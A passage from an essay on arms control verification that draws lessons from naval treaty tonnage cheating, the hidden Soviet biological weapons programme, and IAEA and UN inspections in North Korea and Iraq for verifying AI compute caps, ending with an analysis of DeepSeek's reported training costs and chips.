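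Weapons and Warfare blames appeasement, adding that it was easier and cheaper not to look too closely. In *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39*, the historian Maiolo argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Germany was far more rational than earlier studies had suggested. Arithmetic gives this some support. If every German ship had been a fifth heavier than declared, a fleet nominally at 35% of British tonnage would have been at 42%. Britain would still have had more than twice Germany's tonnage, and might reasonably have preferred that to no limit on Germany at all.

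Silence about the Bismarck's real size still had consequences after that size became legal in June 1938, when the parties raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. That December, Britain told Italy that it would not build above 40,000 tons unless another European country did, according to the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938). The Bismarck already met that condition at 41,700 tons, but Germany had given Britain a figure of 35,000.

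### How far the treaties restrained building

Despite the cheating, the treaties limited construction of the largest and most expensive warships for over a decade. The Washington powers agreed to lay down almost no new capital ships for ten years, and in 1930 the US, Britain and Japan extended the pause to the end of 1936. The 1922 scrapping lists include 13 unfinished American ships, six unfinished and eight planned Japanese ships, and four British ships that were under construction or planned. Each country could convert two of its condemned ships into carriers. Britain laid down two battleships in 1922, as the treaty allowed, and no more until 1937.

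Tight budgets would have prevented some of this building anyway, and avoiding an expensive race was a main reason for signing, as CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) notes. Some of the competition also moved into cruisers. Still, the countries that misstated their ships' weight could not easily have misstated the number of battleships, since each took years to build in a large shipyard. The limits worked best on what outsiders could count. Where a party cheated on weight, the known excesses were mostly between a sixth and a third.

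### From tons to FLOP

Parties to a compute cap would also have to start by defining a unit. Proposed caps are set in FLOP, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as one operation. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step, which could count as one operation or two. Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, so the parties would need a rule for counting repeated work.

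They would then have to deal with numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Operations on 8-bit numbers are faster but less exact than operations on 16-bit numbers. If both count the same, developers have a reason to use 16-bit operations and get more from each one. If an 8-bit operation counts as half, they have a reason to switch to 8-bit operations.

The biggest differences could come from which computation is counted towards a model's total. Suppose the cap is 8 trillion trillion FLOP, and a developer uses 6 trillion trillion on its final training run, 2 trillion trillion on earlier runs that failed and 3 trillion trillion on later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model).

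| What the parties count | Declared total (trillion trillion FLOP) | Under the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only, with 8-bit operations counted as half | 3 | yes |
| Final run only | 6 | yes |
| Final run and fine-tuning | 9 | no |
| Everything | 11 | no |

The first row assumes that the whole run used 8-bit numbers. These figures are invented, but every row is an honest count of the same work, and the highest total is almost four times the lowest. The Mogami, probably the worst violator of the tonnage limit according to Naval Gazing, exceeded it by about a third. A loose definition could therefore weaken a compute cap more than outright lying weakened the naval treaties.

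Once the definition is settled, the developer would again write the declaration itself. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that states might verify limits on military AI by regulating physical characteristics that outsiders can observe, such as size and weight, or by restricting computing hardware. Outsiders could observe a warship's weight, too, and governments still misstated it. Training compute is even harder to observe, which puts a compute cap at a disadvantage. The file containing a finished model reveals roughly how large the model is, but not how long the developer trained it or how many runs failed. A checker would need the developer's records or some independent measurement from the chips. Even an honest total can mislead readers who do not know what it includes, which is part of the dispute over DeepSeek's reported training run.

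Developers would also adapt their work to the unit of measurement, as naval architects did. If the cap covers only training, they could spend more computation on each answer the finished model gives, which would be exempt, as fuel was. If the cap excludes fine-tuning, a developer could declare a modest model and improve it afterwards, much as Japan refitted the Mogamis with bigger guns. Neither would involve a false statement, so better inspection would not help.

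The naval powers used almost the same definition of standard displacement in 1936 as in 1922, because the measurement of weight had not changed. AI training methods change quickly, so the parties to a compute cap would probably have to revise their unit every few years. Each revision would favour some developers over others, as excluding fuel from standard displacement favoured some navies in 1922, so the parties would have to renegotiate part of the cap each time.

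## The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union concealed its biological weapons far more thoroughly than the navies that understated their battleships, which they had to launch in public. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning weapons made from bacteria, viruses or toxins. For almost two decades afterwards it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

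### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was giving up biological weapons, and Britain was proposing a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed such a treaty until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the American and Soviet negotiators then removed the ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other defences.

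When it ratified the treaty, the Soviet government said it had no biological weapons, according to Leitenberg's lecture slides (University of Maryland, 2013). Nobody had the right to check. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of the existing programme.

Scientific ambition was part of the motive for the programme. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) repeats a possibly apocryphal remark attributed to him, that the party would not fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation of biological weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons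 laboratory in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

The United States had given the Soviet Union some reason for distrust, and an excuse to cheat, by overstating its own capability while it was really disarming. After November 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that America was secretly continuing its offensive programme. They stopped in mid-1971, after the CIA and the National Security Council found out. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers he obtained don't mention it either, but this is weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992.

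### Inside Biopreparat

The expansion relied heavily on Biopreparat, an organisation created in 1973 that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 research and production facilities, by Leitenberg's count. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the standard history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. At least seven or eight of the plants were kept mainly for wartime production, and within a year of an order they could together have started producing thousands of tons of agents. An inspector who counted only finished weapons would have missed most of this capacity.

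Each Biopreparat institute had layers of cover stories. Outsiders were told that its work was civilian, which was true of about 15% of it. Many employees were told that the rest was defensive. Only a few people had clearance to know that the purpose was offensive, including 30 of the 4,200 at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia. Others may have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

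### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects livestock. After reports reached the Western press in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed spores from a military laboratory in the city. Some evidence supported the meat explanation. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, and some sheep and cattle had died of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented this explanation in the United States, attributing 79 of 96 infections to eating meat. Several scientists who heard them, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard, found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

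Meselson and his colleagues got into the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced the cases together from a government list of the dead, autopsy notes, gravestones and interviews. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 patients probably were during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

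Five victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Their attendance helped to date the release. Airport records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of the month. Cases caused by tainted meat would not have followed the wind, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory that Monday. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram was released.

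The map disproved the official story but did not show what the laboratory was doing. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allowed. The proof also came 15 years after the outbreak and two years after Russia admitted to the weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

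### Two defectors and a failed inspection process

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had gathered a good deal of intelligence pointing to a Soviet violation. But the British weapons inspector David Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that it took a defector to make the case credible enough for their leaders to act. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders and diplomats raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

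Gorbachev invited a British and American team to visit. The two sides first had to negotiate the number of sites, the length of the visits and the visitors' vaccinations, which gave the institutes time to clean up. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. The hosts kept the team out of some laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At one institute, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old workplace, the hosts said that milling machines were for grinding salt.

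Alibek, who took part in these visits on the Soviet side, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted, under American pressure, that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement, which opened non-military biological sites in all three countries to visits. On further visits to Russian plants in 1993 and 1994, visitors found production halls built to withstand attack and space for filling weapons. According to Kelly, these findings confirmed the intelligence but were not a "smoking gun".

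The process then stalled. Russia insisted on reciprocal visits, and its inspectors went to two sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was worried about its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Russia also demanded detailed rules before it would discuss access to military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

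Kelly thinks the drug industry's reaction contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty still has no standing inspection system.

### Why some technologies are hard to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains such failures by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors need closer access when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more unrelated secrets a close inspection reveals. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a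 "dead zone", because inspectors need more access than a state can safely give.

They tested this on 24 weapon technologies. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Warships: agreements that relied on each state's own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: no agreement. Biological weapons since 1953: agreement without verification |

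The two properties do not explain every case. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, yet governments still misstated what their battleships weighed. Chemical weapons are a bigger problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe score them the same as modern biological weapons, as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, with a narrow military role and a large civilian industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, which chemical companies wanted to limit but did not prevent. So the biology of fermenters and vaccines made it difficult to verify a ban on biological weapons, but the absence of any verification was probably due to politics.

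### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to limit AI will fail, because military AI systems will look like civilian ones and both armies and companies will use AI everywhere. They suggest restricting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. But they did not score data centres, and their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, which they say would mostly have fallen in the dead zone. They also concede that states have had little to gain from limiting such components, so the lack of agreements about them is weak evidence.

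*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters "uneasily between" missiles and biotechnology. A cluster for training advanced models is much harder to hide than a gram of spores because it contains thousands of specialised chips, draws a lot of electricity, needs cooling and depends on a few suppliers. A compute cap that covers every large training run also makes inspection simpler, because inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones.

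They would still have to distinguish a large training run from the chips' other work, such as answering users' questions. An operator can switch between these tasks by loading different software, without changing anything visible from outside. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, such fast conversion makes a technology's uses hard to distinguish.

The integration argument for the dead zone is that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military projects. Daley warns that an inspector checking a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. He also describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict inspectors' access, its rivals become more doubtful and demand more access, and those demands increase the fear of spying. Something similar happened when Pfizer's alarm about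 trade secrets helped turn the United States against inspections altogether.

The opposing argument is that the largest training clusters are few and very expensive, and Vaynman and Volpe treat both traits as signs of low integration. A site used only for training could be fairly isolated, like the nuclear plants where states have accepted inspectors. A data centre that rents chips to thousands of customers, some of them military, is a much worse candidate for inspection. Governments could therefore make inspection more acceptable by keeping large training runs away from military work, but they would lose some flexibility in how they use their chips.

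### What exposed the programme

An accident at Sverdlovsk aroused suspicion, and two defectors explained the weapons programme behind it. Satellite images helped to plan the later visits, but a photograph of a fermenter hall cannot show whether it is for vaccines or weapons. Kelly calls the defectors' information crucial to reaching firm conclusions. The case is encouraging for proposals to use whistleblowers, usually alongside other methods, to verify AI agreements. People who work on a training run may know its size and purpose when outside sensors cannot detect them.

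The Soviet insiders came forward very late, though. Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the treaty came into force. A rough extrapolation from the proportion of fully cleared staff at one institute, Vector, suggests that only about 460 of the programme's 65,000 workers officially knew its purpose. The KGB had two departments in every institute, and it told scientists that the Americans were doing the same work. Pravda reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles stating what it banned. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), even Pasechnik, an institute director, said he had long been unaware that his work violated the treaty. That may have been partly an excuse, but a government can delay scientists' objections to breaking a treaty if it can keep them from reading it.

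The defectors could also reveal only what they knew. Most of the available information comes from former Biopreparat staff. Zilinskas writes that none of the military officers who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. As a result, the programme's civilian half is now fairly well documented, but the plans for using the weapons remain obscure.

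AI companies are more open than Soviet weapons institutes, and many of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But signing a public statement with colleagues is much safer than exposing a secret state project, particularly in a country that imprisons people for doing so. A government could also let only a few trusted people see the total computation used, and it would need fewer of them if AI systems did more of the work.

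An agreement could address some of these weaknesses by requiring each party to tell its AI workers exactly what the limits are and how to report a breach, so that nobody could plead ignorance. It could do much less to protect those workers from their own government. Inspectors would also need independent evidence, because insiders can be mistaken or lie, as some Iraqi defectors later did. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that Western officials treated Pasechnik's account with caution when he arrived. His former colleagues then had more than a year to prepare for visitors. A whistleblower's report about an AI training run would be far more useful if inspectors could reach the site, or secure its records, before the operator could erase them.

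## Inspectors and false declarations in North Korea and Iraq

The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons partly because no outsider had a right to inspect its institutes. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors started work in North Korea in May 1992 and took about two months to find signs that the country had declared too little plutonium. In Iraq, UN inspectors spent years looking for banned weapons and could never establish that the country had none left, although by the end that was essentially true.

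### North Korea's 100 grams

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May it sent the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material and sites. The sites included a small reactor at Yongbyon, which had been running since 1986, and an unfinished plant that North Korea called a radiochemical laboratory. The laboratory was a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

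North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium at Yongbyon, far too little for a bomb, in a single campaign in 1990 using damaged fuel rods. Albright (1994) calculates in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that this would have taken only about 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium. Three results contradicted the declaration.

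The glove boxes gave dates. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the build-up starts again from almost nothing. If R is the amount of americium-241 divided by the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation in years is roughly

ln(1 + R) ÷ 0.0485.

A ratio of 5% means the plutonium is one year old, 10% two years and 16% three years. Plutonium from one campaign should all be the same age, but the IAEA's analyses suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

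The plutonium did not match the waste either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Reprocessing cannot change this share, so it should have been the same in the separated plutonium and in the traces left in the waste, but it was different. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch meant that North Korea had also processed other fuel, so there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

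Finally, the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed, so it would have contained more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought these claims might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove box measurements. North Korea produced few operating records to support its account.

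Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing. If the extra fuel came from an older research reactor, the missing plutonium was at most a few tens of grams. If the fuel came from the Yongbyon reactor, the amount could be several kilograms. American officials knew that the Yongbyon reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload at least half of its fuel. Albright concluded that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons and at least 60 times what it had declared. But he warned that such estimates might be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate the stock, a problem that had also affected estimates during the missile gap.

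### The hidden basement

A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, so the IAEA looked for the waste from producing it. Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 6 to 13 kilograms would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres, enough at the upper end to fill an Olympic swimming pool.

American satellite photographs showed two likely stores at Yongbyon. Workers had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. The other was a building near the reprocessing plant that had two storeys in early pictures but appeared to have only one in later ones, because someone had piled earth around the lower floor. Two IAEA officials visited this building in September 1992, before they saw the pictures, and noticed only a one-storey building containing military equipment.

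North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect either site, objecting that both were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. In the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix answered that military sites were not exempt, and that the agency could not ignore the information when its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. This was a strong reply because, although an enemy's photographs might be misleading, the samples came from a plant that North Korea itself had opened to inspectors.

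In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the agency had never before done for an undeclared site. The IAEA's board backed the request. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and on 1 April the board reported it to the Security Council for non-compliance. The Council merely invited North Korea to comply (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but kept the two sites closed.

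Inspectors could also check North Korea's account by measuring the fuel still in the reactor. It had been there for eight years if it was the original fuel, as North Korea claimed, but only about five if North Korea had replaced it in 1989. The IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions and measure them later. In May 1994 North Korea instead unloaded almost the whole reactor in under a month, using a machine that Western intelligence had not known about. It offered the agency rods from the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell which part of the reactor they had come from, and the IAEA said measuring them would be meaningless.

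An agreement with the US in October 1994 froze the programme and postponed inspection of the waste sites for at least five years. Fischer writes that the US had in effect decided to accept uncertainty about the plutonium already separated, but not the separation of more. In May 2008, after it had tested a nuclear weapon, North Korea gave American diplomats about 18,000 pages of operating records going back to 1986, according to the Arms Control Association. Daily logs on that scale are hard to forge consistently, but they would have been far more convincing in 1992, when inspectors could have compared them with the fuel.

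### The Additional Protocol

The attempt at a special inspection had caused an international crisis. The IAEA had also failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, even though it was inspecting the country. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Countries that accept it must declare more, including some non-nuclear facilities, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

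Under the older agreements, asking to see an undeclared site amounted to an accusation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that such visits are politically much easier to arrange under the Protocol, so they happen much more often. A country can agree to one without seeming to admit that it is under suspicion.

Baker finds that the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. This record is encouraging, but it probably makes the Protocol look more effective than it is. Countries that plan to cheat are less likely to accept the Protocol, and North Korea never has. Undiscovered failures would also be missing from the record.

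### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq could not freely export oil again until it had done so. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with the rest.

Much of what outsiders know about Iraq's response comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to search the country after the 2003 invasion. Its findings, the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), are usually called the Duelfer report after the adviser, Charles Duelfer. One chapter, *Regime Strategic Intent*, describes how Iraq at first declared only part of its chemical weapons and missiles and tried to hide its nuclear and biological programmes altogether.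 Saddam Hussein expected sanctions to last no more than three years.

The inspections were more thorough than Iraq had expected. In June 1991 IAEA inspectors photographed trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The next month Saddam ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons industry, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq had then given up most of what the UN wanted, but this was almost impossible to prove because it had not documented the destruction. One of Saddam's advisers later said that the decision had done Iraq as much harm as invading Kuwait.

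Iraq did keep its technical documents, which would have helped it rebuild the weapons. Security officers moved truckloads of them between safe houses in Baghdad, and at one point sent nuclear papers back and forth across the country in a railway carriage.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it withdrew its declaration and admitted to a larger programme. Guards burned about a quarter of the hidden documents before someone suggested blaming Kamel for hiding them. They took the rest to his chicken farm, where officials arranged for UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, to find them. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had just thrown dirt over them.

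The documents Iraq handed over were genuine, and it expected credit for them. Instead, they convinced UNSCOM that the highest levels of the government had been deceiving it for years. The inspectors then began searching for papers rather than weapons and targeting sites linked to senior officials. Iraq concluded that cooperation brought more scrutiny. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which was broadly right, but they could not confirm it. The Duelfer report cites the example of long-range missiles that Iraq admitted hiding and said it had destroyed by late 1991. The UN could not verify this at the time, and the Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any.

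According to the National Security Archive, UNSCOM's inspections lasted until 16 December 1998, when the US and Britain began bombing Iraq. Inspectors returned under a successor body in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the invasion in March 2003. Saddam had asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" Even the minister in charge of the arms industry wondered whether Saddam had hidden something.

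The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had stocks of these weapons in 2003. Although the group had free access to an occupied country and many of Saddam's senior officials were in custody, it left open the possibility that Iraq had kept a few weapons, too few to matter militarily.

### Was the ambiguity meant for Iran?

The Duelfer report concluded that Saddam kept up doubt about his weapons largely to deter Iran. According to Duelfer's covering message, excerpted by the Acronym Institute, Saddam said he "purposely gave an ambiguous impression about possession as a deterrent to Iran".

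Other evidence fits this explanation. Senior officials generally ranked Iran as Iraq's main enemy, and most Iraqi ground forces faced the Iranian border throughout the sanctions period. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s war. In April 2001, Iran fired more than 60 missiles at a base used by Iranian exiles in Iraq. Saddam feared that inspections would show how weak Iraq had become, and his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid told interrogators that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak.

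But al-Majid also said Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and the Survey Group found no written strategy. The group relied heavily on detainees who faced prosecution and had reasons to shape their accounts. Saddam also had a reason to shape his, because having outwitted Iran was more flattering than having lost control of the evidence. One former minister attributed Saddam's silence to ego. Other officials thought Iran was a long-term danger rather than an imminent one, which would have made the bluff less urgent.

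Iraq also did not act like a country determined to keep others in doubt about its weapons. It officially denied having them, and in December 2002 Saddam told officials to cooperate fully with the inspectors. That month he also told his generals that Iraq had none. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, many senior officers had been unsure until then, so if he was bluffing Iran, he had misled many of his own officers too.

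Some of the behaviour that looked like hiding weapons had other causes. Iraqi officials hid illegal purchases of conventional arms and evidence of human rights abuses. They moved military equipment to protect it from air strikes. Saddam also thought inspectors might reveal his location to American bombers, and in 1998 he kept them out of a party headquarters for that reason, according to a former official.

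Fear of Iran was probably a motive, particularly in the 1990s, but the evidence does not show that it explains Iraq's conduct throughout. This explanation may also exaggerate how much choice Saddam had. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of "deterrence by doubt", a country can end the doubt whenever it likes by admitting inspectors who never make mistakes, but doubts about Iraq remained after it admitted real inspectors.

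### Why absence is harder to prove

North Korea declared a single reprocessing campaign, but a few samples showed plutonium of three different ages, which one campaign could not have produced. Inspectors could therefore show that the declaration was false without finding the missing plutonium. Iraq declared that it had no prohibited weapons, so inspectors there had to confirm that it was not hiding any.

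How much an empty search reassures anyone depends on how much they trusted the country beforehand. Suppose a search has an 80% chance of finding a hidden stock if there is one. Someone who starts out thinking that a stock is as likely as not should put the chance at 17% after the search finds nothing. Someone who starts at 90%, because the country has lied so often, should still put it at 64%. (These figures are invented, and a real inspector would not know the 80% either.)

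Good records would have helped Iraq more than further searches would have. If Iraq had logged each weapon it destroyed in 1991 and kept the remains to be counted, inspectors could have subtracted that total from what it had produced or bought to estimate what was left. Without the log, they had figures for what Iraq had acquired but only its word for how much it had destroyed.

South Africa did much better. It built six nuclear weapons, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993, the government let IAEA inspectors visit sites of their choice, interview former staff and read the old operating records of its uranium enrichment plant. The inspectors could work out how much bomb material the plant had produced, and the result was consistent with South Africa's declaration. South Africa had destroyed many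 of its weapon designs before the disclosure but kept its production records, whereas Iraq had largely kept its know-how but lost the evidence needed to support its declarations.

Openness about records would not have been enough without the political change in South Africa. The country was ending apartheid and wanted normal relations with other countries, so it had little reason to keep a secret stock. It also invited inspectors before anyone had caught it in a long series of false declarations.

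### What AI developers would have to keep

Computation leaves nothing like americium behind, and an operator can change the dates on a computer file. Parties to an AI agreement would therefore depend on records more than nuclear inspectors do, and some of those records would have to predate the agreement. Otherwise, a truthful party might be unable to prove what it already had.

Three kinds of record would be especially useful. Training logs show when a run took place, how many chips it used and how the model improved. Checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, let a checker test the log, for instance by recomputing a short stretch between two of them. Like the fuel rods at Yongbyon, they are much less useful if nobody knows their order. Chip purchase records show how much hardware a party started with, and the seller holds a copy that the buyer cannot alter. Similarly,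 UN inspectors in Iraq could start from the 819 Scud missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied.

A small gap in these records could matter. Suppose a country bought a million H100-equivalents and says it scrapped 50,000 of them before the agreement, but has no proof. At about 40% of their maximum speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 8 trillion trillion FLOP, the compute cap used as an example earlier, in less than five days. A rival would have good reason to ask where the chips went, and even an honest country might be unable to prove its account.

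Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Storing a hundred of them would take 200 terabytes, which costs little compared with training the model. (Saving everything needed to resume training would take several times more space.) Security is a bigger worry, since a thief could use a late checkpoint almost as well as the finished model. Developers may also want to delete records that could help competitors or people suing them.

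The parties could keep their files and deposit only a hash of each one with an outside body. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. An inspector who later saw the file could check whether anyone had altered it since the deposit. The hash would not show that the file was accurate when it was deposited, so it would be best to collect hashes before the parties know what the agreement will limit and which false figures would benefit them.

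Some agreements would not need a full history. A cap on only new training runs could work without old training logs, much as the US accepted uncertainty about North Korea's past plutonium in order to stop further production. The cap would still need an accurate count of chips. An agreement to register existing models would need more of that history, because a party could leave out a model it had already trained.

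Baker argues that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on large training runs could be no harder than nuclear verification has been. The proposed method relies mainly on mechanisms built into AI chips. These mechanisms would still have to be developed, and they could record only what happened after they were in place. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. A sensible early step would be to require companies to keep training and purchase records, which governments could do under their own laws years before they agreed on a treaty or let in foreign inspectors.

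## DeepSeek's training costs and chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek has voluntarily published some of the figures that a compute cap would require developers to report. It put the cost of training one model at about $5.6 million, and the cost of developing that model into another at $294,000. These figures are plausible for what they cover. In February 2026 an unnamed American official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned American chips and would hide the signs. Outsiders could not assess the accusation at the time, but public evidence has since supported part of it.

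### What the $5.6 million covered

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that it ranked alongside the leading American ones. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, with the same computing power but slower links between chips. DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

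That figure is roughly what someone renting the chips would have paid for the final run. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek disclosed that it had excluded research in the report's introduction, but the abstract describes the 2.788 million hours as the model's "full training". V3's last training stage also used the outputs of a model from DeepSeek's R1 series. Judging by what DeepSeek later declared for R1, the 5,000 chip-hours listed for that stage are far too few to include making that model.

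Many people took the $5.6 million as the cost of building a leading AI model. In late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, partly because investors thought AI might need far fewer chips. More than a year later, Quartz (2026) still wrote that R1 "was built for under $6 million", but that figure was for V3, a different model, and covered one training run rather than the whole project.

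SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, tried to estimate the rest. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them cost $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, serving customers, research and training.

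The two accounts are compatible, since a run on 2,048 chips would have occupied about 4% of such a fleet for 57 days. But the larger number is much harder to check, because it comes from a proprietary industry model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. It also combines chips of different speeds. Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many H20s on order. The H20, an export version, has about 15% of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic. If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the fleet was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s.

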